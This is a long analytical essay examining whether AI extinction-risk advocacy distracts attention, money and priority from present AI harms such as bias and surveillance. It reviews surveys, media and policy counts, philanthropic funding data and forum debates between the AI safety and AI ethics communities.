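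Hoes and Gilardi are political scientists at the University of Zurich and belong to neither camp, although Gilardi had co-written a 2024 article with Kasirzadeh calling for research on the effects of stories about AI. In the university's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'", which is also how safety advocates phrase their offer. Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

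Daniel Friedrich had tried a much smaller experiment in late 2023. He asked 82 students about AI safety and about bias in AI, and varied which subject came first. Those who answered the safety questions first thought bias was no less significant and were no less supportive of funding research on it. Their support for policies against bias was somewhat higher (a standardised effect of 0.23). People who worried more about one subject also tended to worry more about the other, with a correlation of 0.28.

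This is weak evidence. If Friedrich split the students evenly, each group had about 41 people, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, so the study could easily have missed a moderate distraction effect. Friedrich compared several outcomes and found only one significant result, and the correlation may only mean that some people worry more than others about everything. Friedrich, who concluded that the two causes are "memetic allies", did the study as a four-week project for an AI governance course run by BlueDot, which trains people for work on AI safety.

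### The public record of 2023

Häggström also cites an analysis by Erich Grunewald, who looked for signs of distraction in the months after the two open letters. Grunewald worked in AI governance and acknowledged being closer to the safety side. Grunewald examined laws, internet searches, social media followers and grants to AI ethics groups (which continued), and drew a comparison with environmentalism.

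The main American AI policy of that period, President Biden's executive order of October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of advanced systems. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and electoral interference. The order and the bills are good evidence that officials had not forgotten present harms, but they do not show what officials would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. President Trump later rescinded the order.

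Grunewald used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, after allowing for interest in AI generally. Ten of the effects could not be distinguished from zero. For each standard deviation increase in interest in existential risk, searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations, searches for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3, and searches for "copyright" fell by 0.3. Grunewald treated copyright as the one possible exception to the finding of no harm, but searches for "AI ethics" also fell slightly, by 0.1, with a confidence interval that excludes zero.

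Searches for "AI ethics" nevertheless rose by a standard deviation after the spring of 2023. If both estimates are right, the topic gained attention overall, but slightly less than it would have otherwise. But the statistical model assumes that no hidden factor drives interest in both existential risk and the other topic, and Grunewald admitted that this is probably false. For example, a newspaper article about the quarrel could lead readers to look up both sides.

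The same difficulty affects the follower counts. AI ethics advocates gained Twitter followers faster during and after spring 2023 than before, and the counts for Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender each jumped suddenly. They were in demand as critics of the open letters, so some of their new followers may have come for the argument about extinction rather than their work on labour or surveillance.

Grunewald's comparison with environmentalism was inconclusive. Some people argue that nobody complains that climate change distracts from overfishing or habitat loss, so AI ethicists should not complain either. Grunewald replied that few environmentalists care only about local and immediate damage, and that the few who do sometimes make this complaint. Air pollution, for example, contributes to about a tenth of all deaths but gets less attention than climate change.

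Grunewald concluded that arguing about distraction is a poor substitute for arguing about how large the risks are. Attention to extinction is wasted if the risk is negligible, even if present harms lose none, but a substantial risk may justify some loss to other subjects. This is right about what people should do, but the critics also claim that present harms do in fact lose attention, and whether that is true doesn't depend on the odds of extinction.

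### What newspapers have covered

Newer studies measure attention directly, though few were designed to test the charge. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that there is still relatively little large-scale research on AI discourse.

Total coverage of AI risk has certainly grown. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that articles related to AI risk rose from 0.31% of the *Wall Street Journal* in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, about 25 times the earlier share, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022. If the newspaper published the same number of articles in both years, and 60% of those on AI risk in 2016 concerned present harms, there would be fewer articles on present harms in 2025 only if that percentage had fallen below 2.4%. The number of articles on present harms is therefore very unlikely to have fallen, at least in this newspaper. Present harms may still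 have received less coverage than they would have without the talk of extinction.

Measurements of AI news coverage suggest that extinction never dominated it. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used a language model to find 12,385 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into seven categories. An article could count in more than one category.

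In American outlets, 37.3% of the articles covered social, economic or environmental harm, 31.1% covered malicious use, 20.2% covered discrimination or toxic content, and 20.0% covered failures and limits of AI systems. The last category includes loss of control and threats to humanity, but also chatbots whose safeguards break easily, so extinction accounts for only part of it.

The category of discrimination is just as mixed. Right-wing American outlets covered it most, in 36.1% of their articles, and many of their examples were of chatbots they considered biased against conservatives. An AI ethics scholar might not consider that the right problem. Allaham and colleagues could also retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they identified, partly because of paywalls, and they report no trend over time. Their figures describe how journalists divided their attention but cannot show whether the open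 letters changed it.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a smaller study of Sweden, does compare periods. Its researchers read opinion pieces and other argumentative texts from the Swedish debate themselves instead of using a model. They found that the emphasis on short-term risks had increased since the release of ChatGPT, and that long-term risk was hardly present. The critics would predict the opposite, but few people in Sweden were talking about extinction in the first place, so the study can't test whether such talk draws attention from present harms.

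### Parliaments and policy documents

Parliamentary debates bear more directly on the version of the charge that concerns regulators. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) draws on a search of 33 parliaments' records for speeches about AI and automation. Of the 19,411 speeches that matched its search terms, 5,317 dealt with work, including wages, skills and control of the workplace. Legislators have clearly not stopped talking about jobs. But the study did not count speeches about extinction, and some speeches about work welcome AI as a source of productivity, so it cannot show whether talk of extinction has displaced talk of present harms.

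The most detailed count of policy texts comes from Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They examined 684 American federal documents on AI, both proposed and enacted, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model recorded which of 24 risks each document mentioned, and whether it set out specific measures against them. Nine of the 24 bear most directly on the dispute:

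| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 32 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

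Each side could again cite an accurate count to support its case. More than twice as many documents mention discrimination as mention machines that pursue their own goals, the fear most closely associated with AI safety. But more documents mention dangerous capabilities than discrimination.

The harms that Whittaker and Zuboff emphasise receive the least attention. Only one document in the collection contains detailed measures against the concentration of power. Fear of rogue machines also appears in few documents, so it is unlikely to be the reason. Hung and colleagues suggest that questions about who gains and who loses from AI are hard to settle because so many groups have a stake in them.

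These counts combine six years, so they show no trend. They also weight a minor bill the same as a major executive order and leave out general laws, including most anti-discrimination laws. Staff at MIT, where the project that classified the documents is based, found that the model tended to mark documents as covering a risk when they only used the language of governance. Several of the researchers did the work through a programme of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, which links them to one side of the dispute, though it is hard to see how that would have affected the counts.

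### Why an editor is different from a survey respondent

Hoes and Gilardi's participants could raise their rating for extinction without lowering their rating for bias, and they did not have to choose which risks to put on an agenda. Editors, ministers and conference organisers do have to choose, because front pages, legislative time and conference sessions are limited. They might be as worried about discrimination as before and still give its place to something else.

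Researchers studying other threats have found this difference between worry and attention. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, used the COVID-19 pandemic to test whether a new threat displaces old ones. They combined surveys in the United States, Italy and China with counts of news stories and Twitter posts. As worry about the virus increased, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it any less. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, found little decline in concern about climate change among 1,858 British residents surveyed in April 2019 and again in June 2020.

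If AI works the same way, one would expect Hoes and Gilardi's result even if the critics are right about newspapers and governments. The comparison is imperfect, because a pandemic and climate change are separate subjects, while a journalist who writes about extinction from AI may well mention bias in the same article. It still shows that steady worry is poor evidence of steady attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on chatbots that seem human, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas and regulators' attention.

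The summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is the clearest case of a fixed agenda. Of its four roundtables on risk, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The British government said it did not mean to minimise these wider harms, but thought other international processes and national governments could handle them better.

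Grunewald counted this as some evidence of crowding out, although whether the summit drew attention from present harms depends on what the government would have done otherwise. Present harms had fewer places on the programme than they would have had at a general summit on AI, but they got a roundtable that would not have happened without a summit. The loss is clearer in the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the same summit and whose second edition dropped the first edition's section on bias.

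Competition for attention is weaker where an agenda can expand. Research conferences accept more papers every year, and the share on safety has risen without reducing the share on ethics.

### A study that would settle it

Researchers could test the charge where it is most plausible, which is where space is limited, as on front pages and in committee hearings and summit sessions. They would record the total number of places available and label each item as dealing with present harms, extinction, both or neither. If they had to assign each item to only one of the two subjects, they would be assuming that the subjects compete.

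Researchers would then need extinction to receive more coverage at some times than at others for reasons unrelated to AI. Other news could create this variation, since a famous scientist's warning gets less space if an earthquake happens the same day. Researchers could compare many warnings that came out on quiet days with similar ones that other news buried, and track coverage of present harms over the following weeks. If that coverage fell after the well-publicised warnings but not after the buried ones, the critics would be right about the press. If it rose instead, talk of extinction would be increasing coverage of present harms.

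A study of legislators would need a different design. Campaign groups already send them briefings, and a willing group could let researchers choose at random which offices receive one on extinction, one on present harms, both or neither. The researchers would then count each office's questions, amendments and bills over the next year. The important comparison would be between offices that received only the extinction briefing and offices that received neither. Because legislators in the same chamber influence one another, assigning whole state legislatures would be safer, but the United States has only 50, too few to detect a small effect.

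A scholar from each side should help design the study, because Friedrich and Grunewald both had ties to AI safety and the critics have produced no comparable measurements. The two would have to agree in advance how large a loss counts as distraction, because with enough data even a drop from 60 articles a month to 59 would be statistically significant, though neither side would have much reason to care about it.

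## The charge that safety work absorbs the money

Critics say that the safety movement draws away money as well as attention. Shazeda Ahmed, an information scholar who studies the movement, says in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that the belief in AGI as the key to solving social problems receives "far more funding" than work on the everyday harms of AI. Her comparison combines the money companies spend on building AGI with the money donors spend on keeping it under control, and the money spent on building AGI does not reach safety researchers.

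Funding totals show only whether safety or ethics receives more money. They don't show whether safety takes money from ethics, since safety's donors might never have funded ethics. Donors could also use their money to shape which risks governments and companies take seriously, even if no ethics group lost a grant.

### What each side receives

The largest donor to AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and building up the field. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. It counts biosecurity separately. Nearly all of this money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In a recruitment post,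 *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff expect about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, estimates that ten other funders together gave roughly $150 million in 2025 and may give nearly $800 million in 2026. The 2026 figure is shaky because it includes $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the guide's compiler got that number by doubling Longview's growth in the first half of the year. Some money may also be counted twice, because these funders sometimes give through one another.

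On the other side, ten foundations announced a joint initiative on AI in the public interest on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley Park summit. Their announcements gave a figure of $200 million but described it differently. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* says the foundations already "have $200 million invested in this field", which suggests past grants. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Joins Philanthropic Coalition, Vice President Harris to Support Public Interest AI* (2023) says they are joining forces "to invest $200 million", which suggests new grants.

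In October 2025, MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a larger initiative, a five-year programme by ten foundations. The total covers a pooled fund and grants that each foundation makes separately for the same aims, such as the $10 million in MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*. Six of the ten foundations had also joined the 2023 initiative, so adding the two totals may count some grants twice.

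| Funder | Period | Amount | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million | Technical safety, security, building the field |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026, expected | Over $1 billion | The same |
| Ten other safety funders | 2025 | About $150 million | Mostly AI safety; rough estimates |
| Ten other safety funders | 2026, expected | Nearly $800 million | The same, plus OpenAI Foundation work on biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people |
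| Ten foundations, 2023 initiative | Not stated | $200 million | Democracy, public-interest innovation, workers, transparency, international rules |
| Humanity AI | Five years from 2025 | $500 million | Democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour, security |

The ten Humanity AI foundations together plan to spend an average of $100 million a year, about a fifth of what the safety donors gave in 2025. Coefficient Giving alone may commit ten times that average in 2026. Its largest safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, is more than the ten foundations' yearly average.

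The Humanity AI figure also overstates what ethics researchers receive. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, the pooled fund first gave $8 million to 12 organisations. Timnit Gebru's DAIR and the AI Now Institute got $500,000 each, but so did a centre that supports journalists, a group that advises colleges on adopting AI, and the Council on Foreign Relations. The largest award, $3 million, went to a project led by Data & Society on how communities can influence the AI they use.

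The totals also make the gap look wider than it is in other ways. Coefficient Giving counts money it has committed, including grants that last several years, such as $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI. The ethics totals leave out university salaries, public research grants and foundations outside the two coalitions. Neither side's totals include what AI companies spend on their own staff.

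A dollar also buys less research in AI safety than in AI ethics. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to budget for competitive salaries and more computing power, while a scholar who interviews welfare claimants needs neither. This may help explain why safety and ethics papers made up almost equal shares of the papers at the conferences Silva and Oduro studied in 2025, despite the difference in donations. But these adjustments are unlikely to close a gap this large, and the critics are right that donors give far more to safety.

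### Would ethics have had the money?

None of the 14 foundations in the two public-interest coalitions appears among the 11 funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The bulletin doesn't list every funder, and a foundation can give to safety without being known for it. Still, if safety work had grown because traditional supporters of AI ethics began funding it, one would expect at least a few of them to be listed.

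If Coefficient Giving's leaders stopped worrying about AI, the money it spends on AI safety would more likely go to its other causes than to audits of hiring tools. It funds about a dozen causes, and in 2026 it was also expanding its work on global health, farm animal welfare and biosecurity.

A transfer of money from ethics to safety is most plausible at the few funders that support both, because the same people divide one budget. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may spend $250 million in 2026 on what it calls AI resilience, which includes model safety. It also awards $50 million to 163 American charities, arts groups and local news organisations (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). These grants are meant to help recipients explore uses of AI, so they are a poor substitute for research on discrimination, though recipients are free to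 reject the technology.

Coefficient Giving has a programme closer to the concerns of AI ethics. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes the programme's offer of $10–30 million for research, policy and other work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. Applicants could not just propose a new AI tool. But the programme's title refers to "an Era of Transformative AI", so a scholar who rejects the safety movement's forecasts might hesitate to apply. Safety money has also reached ethics researchers through the Future of Life Institute's grants to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

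Erich Grunewald, whose analysis of attention in 2023 found little sign of distraction, also looked at the income of groups that work on present harms. Grunewald collected grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League and a smaller group, AI for the People:

| Donor and recipient | Earlier grant | Grant in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to DAIR | $1.00 million over 3 years (2021) | $1.10 million over 2 years |
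| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over 5 years (2021) | $1.33 million over 3 years |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.20 million over 2 years (2021) | $0.35 million over 2 years |

Ford's yearly support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. Ford made both its 2023 grants in August, after the pause letter and the extinction statement. MacArthur also gave the Algorithmic Justice League $500,000 over two years.

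Grunewald concluded roughly that these grants make it implausible that the open letters caused a sudden collapse in funding. They are much weaker evidence against a gradual loss. Grunewald covered three well-known groups and two donors over a few months, and acknowledged that foundations can take longer to change course. One possible loss on the list is MacArthur's two-year, $1 million grant to DAIR in 2021, which had no recorded renewal by late 2023. But Humanity AI, which MacArthur helped to found, supported DAIR in 2026. As with newspaper coverage, a group may also receive more than before but less than it would have otherwise.

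Ahmed does not name an organisation that lost a grant to safety work, either in the UCLA interview or in her 2023 essay on the movement. Some companies did cut their ethics teams. Twitter dismissed its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company, and Microsoft cut its ethics and society team early in 2023, during a round of 10,000 redundancies. Both companies were dismissing staff in many departments, and both cuts came before the pause letter. The cuts show how insecure such jobs are, but they don't show that safety researchers got the money.

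Ethics might lose people rather than money. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a study by Ahmed and her colleagues, opens with an imaginary computer science student interested in the ethical consequences of technology. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced machines, and decides on a career addressing risks from AI. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and, in spare time, reads papers on how to make them safer. If many real students follow that path because safety groups can pay for reading groups, fellowships and jobs, ethics loses future researchers even though its grants continue. To find out, someone would have to ask people who took this path what they would otherwise have worked on.

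The two fields are also more likely to compete for future donors than to have competed for past ones. Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new philanthropic money and is enlarging safety organisations now so that they will be ready to spend it. Some new donors might be open to funding either field. If they hear first from advisers who specialise in safety, ethics groups could miss out on money they might otherwise have received, and records of past grants would not show this.

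### How money builds a field

Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton began their study in the spring of 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, was giving heavily to effective altruist and longtermist causes through his FTX Future Fund. Ahmed had known of the people interested in these ideas since graduate school. In the podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), she said she wanted to see what a sudden supply of money would do for a small, close community that already had members in influential places.

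*From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (Ahmed, 2023) first identifies the research, fellowships, institutions and community activities that donors were paying for, then describes what these produced. It also examines the movement's founding texts. It concentrates on web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

Each of these draws people into the field or spreads its ideas. Someone who has read Bostrom can find others debating the same questions on a forum, and 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, can then direct them to a job in AI safety. Forecasters predict when models will reach particular benchmarks, and when a model reaches one early, some in the field take that as a reason to spend more on safety. Competitions offer prizes of up to $1 million in total, and organisers increasingly hold them at ordinary computer science conferences,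 where they reach people with no prior interest in the subject.

Ahmed accepts that a growing number of safety researchers have no connection with effective altruism, but argues that they still pass through institutions that effective altruists shaped. Donors can therefore influence which problems researchers take seriously without telling anyone what to conclude. She asks whether the result might be an "epistemic monoculture", in which one set of ideas crowds out the others.

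Some people who want better safety research share this worry. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites Ahmed and her colleagues' observation that the safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish their materials so outsiders can check them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that safety researchers escaped academia's burdens by building a separate intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

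The study is better suited to showing the channels through which money can spread ideas than to showing how much difference the money made. Because the researchers looked for funded activities, they were bound to find donors behind much of what they described. They also deliberately left out the AI ethics community, which has its own fellowships, conferences and friendly foundations, so the study cannot show whether the safety field is unusually dependent on its donors.

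FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and its Future Fund dissolved. Ahmed told Hendrix that she had asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the whole community vanished within a year, but the community grew instead. Its influence evidently did not depend on Bankman-Fried's money, though it may still have needed other donors, since Open Philanthropy continued to give.

### From grants to influence over risk

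The evidence that donors shape the safety field's research is strong, and much of it comes from the donors themselves. Coefficient Giving considers it part of its job to create organisations it thinks should exist. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. In one case, it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. A few dozen people can therefore decide within weeks that a subject will have researchers.

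It is harder to show that the money changes what governments and the public regard as a risk. Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist groups spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, but did not say where the figure came from. Ahmed adds that philanthropists pay for journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and worries that some arrive with views they learned from the safety movement. These programmes give their funders access, but the fellows may not change an office's priorities, because members of Congress who already fear advanced AI may be the most likely to want a fellow.

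Ahmed's complaint about disclosure does not depend on how well the fellowships work. Some computer science professors used FTX money to buy themselves out of teaching and thought of it as just another grant, without asking what the donor wanted to achieve. Ahmed says that she and her colleagues also saw forum posts advising people not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. Readers need to know who paid for research to judge it, as with studies funded by tobacco companies. Safety researchers could adopt a disclosure rule without changing their views.

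Defenders of the safety movement can reply that ethics research also has patrons, including technology companies. Gebru once worked for Google, and the ethics researchers on the Council of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI include employees of IBM and Hugging Face. Several of the Humanity AI foundations also owe their wealth to the industry. The Packard fortune came from Hewlett-Packard and Pierre Omidyar's from eBay. In their reply to the pause letter, Gebru and her co-authors distrusted academics who depended on Silicon Valley's money, and the same suspicion can apply to their own field.

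Foundations that fund work on present harms also decide which of those harms to address. In September, Humanity AI (2026) invited American non-profits to apply for $10 million for projects led by the communities that AI affects. It limited the call to education, labour and the arts, three of its five subjects. Its 2025 announcement had put automated decisions about credit and lending under "security", one of the two it left out. A group that wanted to challenge a biased lending system would therefore have struggled to qualify.

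This reply shows that donors steer both fields, but not that they steer them equally. Humanity AI's money comes from ten foundations with different interests, while one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz, supplies most of the money for AI safety and could redirect the field by changing their minds. But safety donors' influence need not work against ethics scholars. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another large safety donor, supports liability laws and labelling requirements for AI, and many critics of the industry want similar rules.

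Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list funding among the scarce resources that the two fields struggle over, but they did not study it, so it is still unclear how far donors determine which risks companies and governments recognise. To find out, researchers would have to trace funding in AI ethics as closely as Ahmed and her colleagues traced it in AI safety, and then trace what officials did with the advice that each side's donors had paid for.

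## The charge that present harms are treated as a means

Critics also suspect that safety advocates bring up bias, surveillance or exploited labour because these subjects win allies, or because controlling today's systems is good practice for controlling more powerful ones. If so, advocates would drop present harms once they stopped being useful. Nobody can observe motives directly, but people can check what advocates do when addressing present harms becomes inconvenient.

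Some of the suspicion comes from how safety researchers have treated ethics scholars. Bristow and colleagues record complaints that safety researchers dismissed work on algorithmic harm as "pet issues" or an argument about status, and gloated when the press took up safety researchers' ideas. Someone who thinks an uncontrollable machine is impossible will also find it hard to believe that people who warn of one are sincere.

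### Three reasons to care about present harms

A safety advocate may think that present harms matter in themselves, but less than extinction. Geoffrey Hinton took this position in 2023, when *Rolling Stone* asked him about the risks that Timnit Gebru had described in *Stochastic Parrots*. Silva and Oduro quote his answer that machines replacing people as the "apex intelligence" are "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", and take it as a sign that the field does not consider discrimination catastrophic enough to address. But like Gebru and Torres, they leave out the end of his sentence, which Häggström includes: "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently."

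The missing words contradict Silva and Oduro's reading, since Hinton wanted people to address discrimination at once. He still ranked it second. A scholar who thinks extinction very unlikely can fairly object to that ranking, but giving a harm lower priority is different from treating it as a means.

An advocate may also see present harms as early examples of a larger problem. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in Vox that alignment is to some extent "the problem of AI bias writ (terrifyingly) large", a line quoted in a forum post, *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*. Brauner and Chan make a similar argument about shared causes. This view gives safety researchers a lasting reason to study some present harms but not others. A lending model that picks up prejudice from its training data is a good example of a system doing what nobody intended, but a face-recognition system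 that police use to watch protesters does what its owners want, so it offers few lessons about control.

The critics' charge concerns a third attitude, that present harms matter only as a way to build support. Few people would admit to this in public, so a pure example is hard to find. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close. It grants that the campaign group ControlAI used warnings of extinction to win over more than a hundred parliamentarians, but calls extinction the wrong message for getting the public to organise, vote and write letters. It argues that campaigners should start with what people already worry about. The post also gives a non-tactical reason, that companies and investors are shaping the rules for a technology that will affect everyone.

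### What Tegmark said about extinction

Silva and Oduro also quote Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, as saying that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". He said it on the American news programme Democracy Now! on 1 June 2023, two days after the extinction statement appeared. The transcript is titled *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*.

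Another guest, Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League, had just described police surveillance of protesters and false arrests based on face recognition in Detroit. Petty regretted that the mostly white men now warning of future risks had not listened when women raised existing ones years earlier. The host asked Tegmark to respond and to address the charge that talk of extinction distracts from such harms.

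Tegmark said he strongly supported everything Petty had said. He compared choosing between the two kinds of risk to giving up cancer prevention because it distracts from stroke prevention. Immediately after the remark that Silva and Oduro quote, he said, "Let's work together, tackle all the issues".

Tegmark's answer contains traces of all three attitudes. He called Petty's subjects "very important problems", said they showed people already giving machines too much control, and warned that infighting helps the technology industry's lobbyists. His remark about extinction is trivially true, since dead people suffer no discrimination, and it does not imply that discrimination is unimportant while people are alive. But it undermines his comparison with medicine. Neither cancer nor stroke has priority over the other, whereas Tegmark treats survival as a condition for everything else, which is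 a reason to put preventing extinction ahead of reducing present harms whenever the two conflict. Tegmark (2023) had already argued in an essay for TIME that it was shortsighted to focus solely on risks such as bias and lost jobs, because superintelligence could make all other problems moot.

Yoshua Bengio, who was also on the programme, held two of these attitudes at once. He said that AI-driven disinformation could destabilise democracy, which would be "bad in itself" and would also make it harder to deal with the existential risk.

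### What people write on the forums

Effective altruists and safety researchers discuss alliances with ethics scholars openly on the Effective Altruism Forum and a related site, LessWrong. Anyone can post there, so a post shows that somebody holds a view but not how common it is. But people writing for fellow members have less reason to flatter outsiders than they would in an open letter.

Many of the reasons safety advocates give for an alliance are strategic. One participant urged effective altruists to help ethics scholars achieve their goals, because most of the criticism came from those scholars and because a movement that ignored people's present needs would lose influence. Another said that most safety people they had spoken to were happy to use the public's other worries about AI to strengthen support for shared policy goals. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests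 that safety advocates warned the public before they had built a coalition that could channel people's anger into politics, and that violence may have been a foreseeable result.

Others argued from principle. In the discussion about helping ethics scholars, one person replied that people should say others are right when they agree with them, whether or not it serves a strategy. Masley similarly thinks the backlash against data centres could lead more people to think seriously about AI, but that safety advocates should not repeat the misleading statistics behind much of it and, to Masley's knowledge, do not.

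Ngo, then an OpenAI employee, complained in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that some people in the movement exaggerated the risks of existing models to win popular support. Someone replied that they had seen no evidence of this from the campaigner whose post Ngo had linked, and Ngo conceded that the complaint relied on an appeal to intuition.

*There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* proposes a "moral trade", in which each group helps with the other's aims because both gain by their own standards. Its author rejects Piper's comparison, sees little in common between the two problems, and thinks an AGI that merely reproduced American racism would be among the best outcomes anyone could hope for. The author also argues that Gebru's departure from Google should worry alignment researchers, because a company that will not listen to concerns about racism, which the public understands,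 is even less likely to listen to stranger ones. Critics could reasonably object that this uses Gebru's treatment as evidence about someone else's prospects. But the author offers the exchange openly and does not claim to share Gebru's priorities.

Some forum members were wary of broad alliances without ruling them out. One, who thought it might be a good time for the two communities to work together, warned that an alliance could dilute each group's goals and lead safety researchers to stop saying things their allies found odd. Another thought that talk of present harms unrelated to alignment mostly distracts people from understanding superintelligence, the reverse of the critics' complaint about attention. This person would have felt differently if good, politically feasible policies already existed and needed only a bigger coalition. In the discussion of *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second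 Cause*, one participant wanted supporters on both the left and the right, to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue like climate change. Another replied that safety advocates' aversion to the left had already done harm by leading them to join the AI companies.

The insider who came closest to describing the alleged conduct, a forum member, said that some people in AI governance proposed rules for today's narrow systems purely to slow progress, not for the reasons ethics scholars would give. The member warned that this could provoke a backlash but did not name any proposal.

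### Does an ally's motive matter?

An ally who joins for convenience may leave when priorities conflict, and the two agendas do sometimes conflict. A reader gave examples in a comment on *More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI*, Friedrich's post on the student survey. Some analysts of extinction risk have wanted only a few companies to develop advanced AI, to reduce racing, but this concentrates power. Others wanted to keep significant chip production out of developing countries. A government that took extinction seriously might also restrict civil liberties in ways that nobody would accept if the risk were low. The reply was that the two fields disagree about facts, not moral principles, and that other laws could limit the concentration of power.

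Motive also affects what an ally hopes will happen. *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, a LessWrong post, argues that work on current harms may prevent minor catastrophes while letting dangerous development continue. It argues that reckless development would probably cause an accident that turned the public against AI, as Chernobyl did with nuclear power. The title suggests that the post is a provocation, and nothing indicates that safety groups follow its advice. But a person who cared about present harms only as a means would have no objection in principle to letting them happen.

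Defenders can reply that members of a coalition rarely share motives. Leicht, in *The Flood*, an essay on the politics of AI, describes the alliance that safety groups joined in 2025 to fight a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Its members ranged from loyal Democrats to right-wing populists and included child-safety groups and unions. If an audit protects a job applicant from a biased hiring tool, the applicant benefits regardless of why people voted for the audit. Brauner and Chan likewise call for cooperation between people "with potentially different motivations".

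Even an advocate who sincerely cares about discrimination may give up progress against it to reduce the risk of extinction, if they care about extinction more.

### A bill that trades one rule for another

Suppose a bill contains two rules. One requires AI developers to let outsiders test new models for catastrophic dangers, and the other requires companies to test hiring tools for discrimination. The bill has a 50% chance of passing. A committee chair offers to drop the discrimination rule, which would raise the chance to 60%.

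If a partner values the catastrophic-risk rule at C and the discrimination rule at D, keeping both rules is worth 0.5 × (C + D) to them, and the deal is worth 0.6 × C. The deal is therefore better if 0.1 × C is greater than 0.5 × D, which means C is more than five times D.

A safety advocate who cares about discrimination only as a means sets D at zero and accepts the deal. One who cares about it for its own sake accepts only if the catastrophic-risk rule seems more than five times as valuable. An advocate who sees bias as an early example of a larger problem might fight to keep the tests, because researchers could learn from them, but not a right to compensation for rejected applicants. An ethics scholar who thinks the catastrophic danger is imaginary sets C at zero and refuses the deal, but would accept the opposite one.

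Accepting the deal does not prove that an advocate was insincere. If it doubled the catastrophic-risk rule's chance of passing from 30% to 60%, anyone who valued that rule even slightly more than the discrimination protections would accept. Refusing does not prove sincerity either, because an advocate who cares nothing about discrimination may still need the same allies next year. Better evidence is how much the chance of passing has to rise before an advocate will accept.

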